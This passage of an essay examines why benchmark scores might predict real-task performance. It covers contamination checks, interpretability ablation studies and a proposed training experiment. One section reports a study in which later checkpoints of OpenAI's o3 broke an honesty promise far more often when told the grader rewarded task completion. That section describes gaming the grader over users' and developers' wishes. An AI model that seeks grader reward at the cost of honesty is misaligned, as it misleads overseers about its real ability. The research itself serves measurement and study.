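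Facts that the model first learned to produce in its own words generally carried over to other formats, but facts it first learned in another format often failed to carry over to its own words. A forecaster who wants a score that carries over to other tasks should therefore probably prefer questions with written answers over multiple-choice questions. This evidence concerns simple facts, though, and skills such as algebra might carry over more easily.

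Changing a question's format doesn't fully rule out memorization, since a model trained on the original might still recognize it. Newly written questions avoid this problem, but a lower score on them could also mean that they are harder. One way to check is to give both sets to models trained before the original benchmark appeared. If those models score equally well on both sets and a newer model does worse on the new one, the newer model was probably trained on the original questions.

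Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution by measuring loss only on text from 2025, and all of their models came out before then. Memorized passages therefore can't explain why the loss on this text agreed with the benchmark rankings. The benchmarks were older, so some models could have seen those questions.

### Looking inside the network

The most direct test is to find the internal computation a model uses on a benchmark and check whether the model also uses it on the target task. If it does, disabling that computation should worsen performance on both. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have carried out parts of this test.

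Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that support ten abilities, including deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability with the help of another AI model. Then they estimated which parameters mattered most for those questions, set about 1% of the parameters in one type of layer to zero, and ran ten well-known benchmarks. The effect of disabling an ability is

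impact = (original score − new score) / (original score − score from guessing).

If a four-choice benchmark falls from 80% to 58%, for example, the impact is 22/55, or 0.4.

Every benchmark depended on several abilities. GSM8K is supposed to test mathematics, but it depended most on recalling facts and understanding relationships between things, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Some impacts were negative, meaning the score improved after the researchers disabled the ability.

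Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to find the parameters for quantitative reasoning, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution. If models use different parameters for different formats, the procedure could have missed the ones they use for quantitative reasoning in written solutions. It is therefore too early to conclude that GSM8K hardly tests mathematics.

Elhelo and colleagues found evidence of this kind of separation. For each fact and format, they searched four models for a small set of components whose removal would make the model answer incorrectly in that format only. In a typical case, removing the components reduced accuracy by 29 to 89% in the intended format and by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats.

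This result is weaker evidence against shared storage than it looks, because the search rewarded sets of components that didn't affect the other formats. If an answer depends on both shared and separate components, such a search will find the separate ones. The result shows only that formats don't share all their components, and some formats did overlap. When a model reasoned in writing before answering, it relied more on components belonging to other formats. The written reasoning that many models now produce might therefore make a benchmark score depend less on the format of the questions.

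There is also evidence that models can use one internal operation in several tasks. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave models small tables listing details about people, such as their jobs and cities. In one run, the model had to find Alice's job. In another, with a different table, it had to find Bob's city. When they copied an internal state from the first run into the second, the model answered with Alice's city from the second table. The copied state apparently encoded "look up Alice" without the answer or the type of information requested. This worked every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

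They then identified three operations on separate tasks (looking up a value, adding and comparing) and connected them to perform a sensor-calibration task that needed all three, without fitting anything to the new task. The combination was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% in a reference run that used the model's own internal states. When they changed an early input, the final answer changed correctly in 99% of cases.

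This shows that the operations are compatible, but the researchers connected them, and a model might solve the same task differently on its own. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with small networks whose workings they knew. Two networks behaved identically, but one used a certain internal state and the other used a duplicate of it. Changing the original state redirected the first network in all 64 cases and the second in none. Further experiments suggested that Qwen and Gemma do use the same kind of internal state when they look up records.

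All of these tasks are much simpler than a benchmark. *H-Probes* (2026) comes closer. It starts with artificial problems about small tree diagrams and looks for internal signals that represent depth and distance in the tree. Similar signals appeared when models worked on the GSM8K benchmark, and there was some evidence that disabling them affected the answers. The study cautions that disabling them can also disturb other, correlated signals, so the result doesn't establish that the models need the depth and distance signals.

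Internal signals can also show what a benchmark leaves out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek et al., 2025) uses them to sort the questions in more than a dozen benchmarks by the concepts each question activates in five open models. This identifies concepts on which a model is weak and concepts that a benchmark rarely tests. A forecaster could then check whether a target task depends on the rarely tested concepts.

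Researchers are unlikely to fully explain how a large model produces its answers in the near future. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete explanation has proven difficult and that Anthropic's team has moved towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

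Forecasters may not need to explain everything in a language model, though. Climate scientists verified the snow mechanism without explaining everything else in their models, because they only had to find what made the models differ. Forecasters could similarly measure one computation in many language models and check whether the models that perform it better also score higher on both the benchmark and the target task. Most interpretability studies look at a handful of models and describe what they have in common, so they provide little evidence about why scores differ.

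### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can also get a high score by learning what the grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually a program that serves as a proxy for what the developers want. As long as the grader's scores match what they want, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do the task well, so their scores can't distinguish them.

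Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished following the grader from following users or developers by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour while users or developers prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy is then more likely than the other to do what its own documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

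They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
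| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests that asked only about style, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader. Their response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

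X and Y can also rise together because a model has learned to produce what graders reward. If graders score both the benchmark and the target task, and reward similar things in each, such a model will do well on both. A forecast based on the benchmark will then look accurate until someone uses the model where nobody is grading it, or where the grader overlooks something important. Tuning in climate models creates the same kind of problem.

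Højmark and colleagues didn't measure how much of any benchmark score comes from this. On a mathematics test with a correct answer key, satisfying the grader is nearly the same as solving the problem. The effect should be larger where a model can more easily satisfy the grader without doing the work, such as when a program checks code with only a few tests.

### Grading the candidates

Klein and Hall grade an emergent constraint as potential if it rests on statistics alone, promising if it has a specific explanation, and confirmed if evidence supports that explanation. The table applies these grades to the four candidates and to the two rival explanations that these experiments support.

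| Explanation for why scores rise together | Grade | Evidence for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A lower loss raises both scores | Promising | The scoring steps are well understood, and Zhang and colleagues found that loss predicts rankings after equal practice. Nobody has changed the loss on purpose and predicted two scores. |
| Both tasks use the same elementary skills | Promising | Chen and colleagues combined operations from separate tasks, but Elhelo and colleagues found partly separate parameters for the same fact. Neither study explains differences in benchmark scores between models. |
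| Both tasks demand the same abilities | Potential | Demand ratings predict success on new benchmarks. Nobody has shown that a missing ability causes the failures. |
| A constant chance of failure per unit of task length | Potential | The curve roughly fits, but repeated runs and Zhao's arithmetic chains cast doubt on the reason for it. |
| Rival: practice for the type of test | Confirmed for multiple-choice tests | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the gap, removed it, and made it vanish by changing the format. |
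| Rival: learning what graders reward | Promising | Højmark and colleagues found it in one training run, but its effect on benchmark scores is unknown. |

Some of these grades are debatable. The demand ratings come with the explanation that models fail because they lack a required ability. This explanation adds little to the prediction itself, and it doesn't identify what in a model's training creates the ability. Someone who accepts it as a specific explanation would grade the demand ratings as promising.

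The best-tested explanation is therefore one that makes scores less informative about capability. Forecasters should check whether models have had similar preparation before interpreting a difference in their scores, even if they can't yet explain what the rest of the score measures.

The link from loss to score is the closest of the four candidates to confirmation. The following study could confirm it:

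1. Choose a skill that a benchmark and a practical task both need, such as converting units. Write new questions for both, so that no model can have seen them.
2. Train several dozen small models from scratch with the same design and compute. Vary only how much of the training text involves the skill, and replace what is left out with other text.
3. Give every model the same practice in both question formats, using questions that don't need the skill.
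4. Measure each model's loss on the steps of the written solutions, and publish the predicted scores before running either test.
5. Find the parts of the network that the models use for the benchmark, disable them, and run the practical task again.

Suppose the extra text raises the benchmark score from 35% to 74%, as in the earlier ten-step example. If the practical task takes five such steps, its score should rise from 59% to 86%. If the extra text mainly taught the models something about the benchmark, the benchmark score would still rise, but the practical task's score would barely change.

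The researchers could also train larger models on less of this text, so that they reach the same loss as the smaller ones. If loss is the link, both groups should get the same scores. If the larger models consistently scored higher, something other than loss would have to explain the difference, and the researchers could look for it by comparing the two groups' internal computations.
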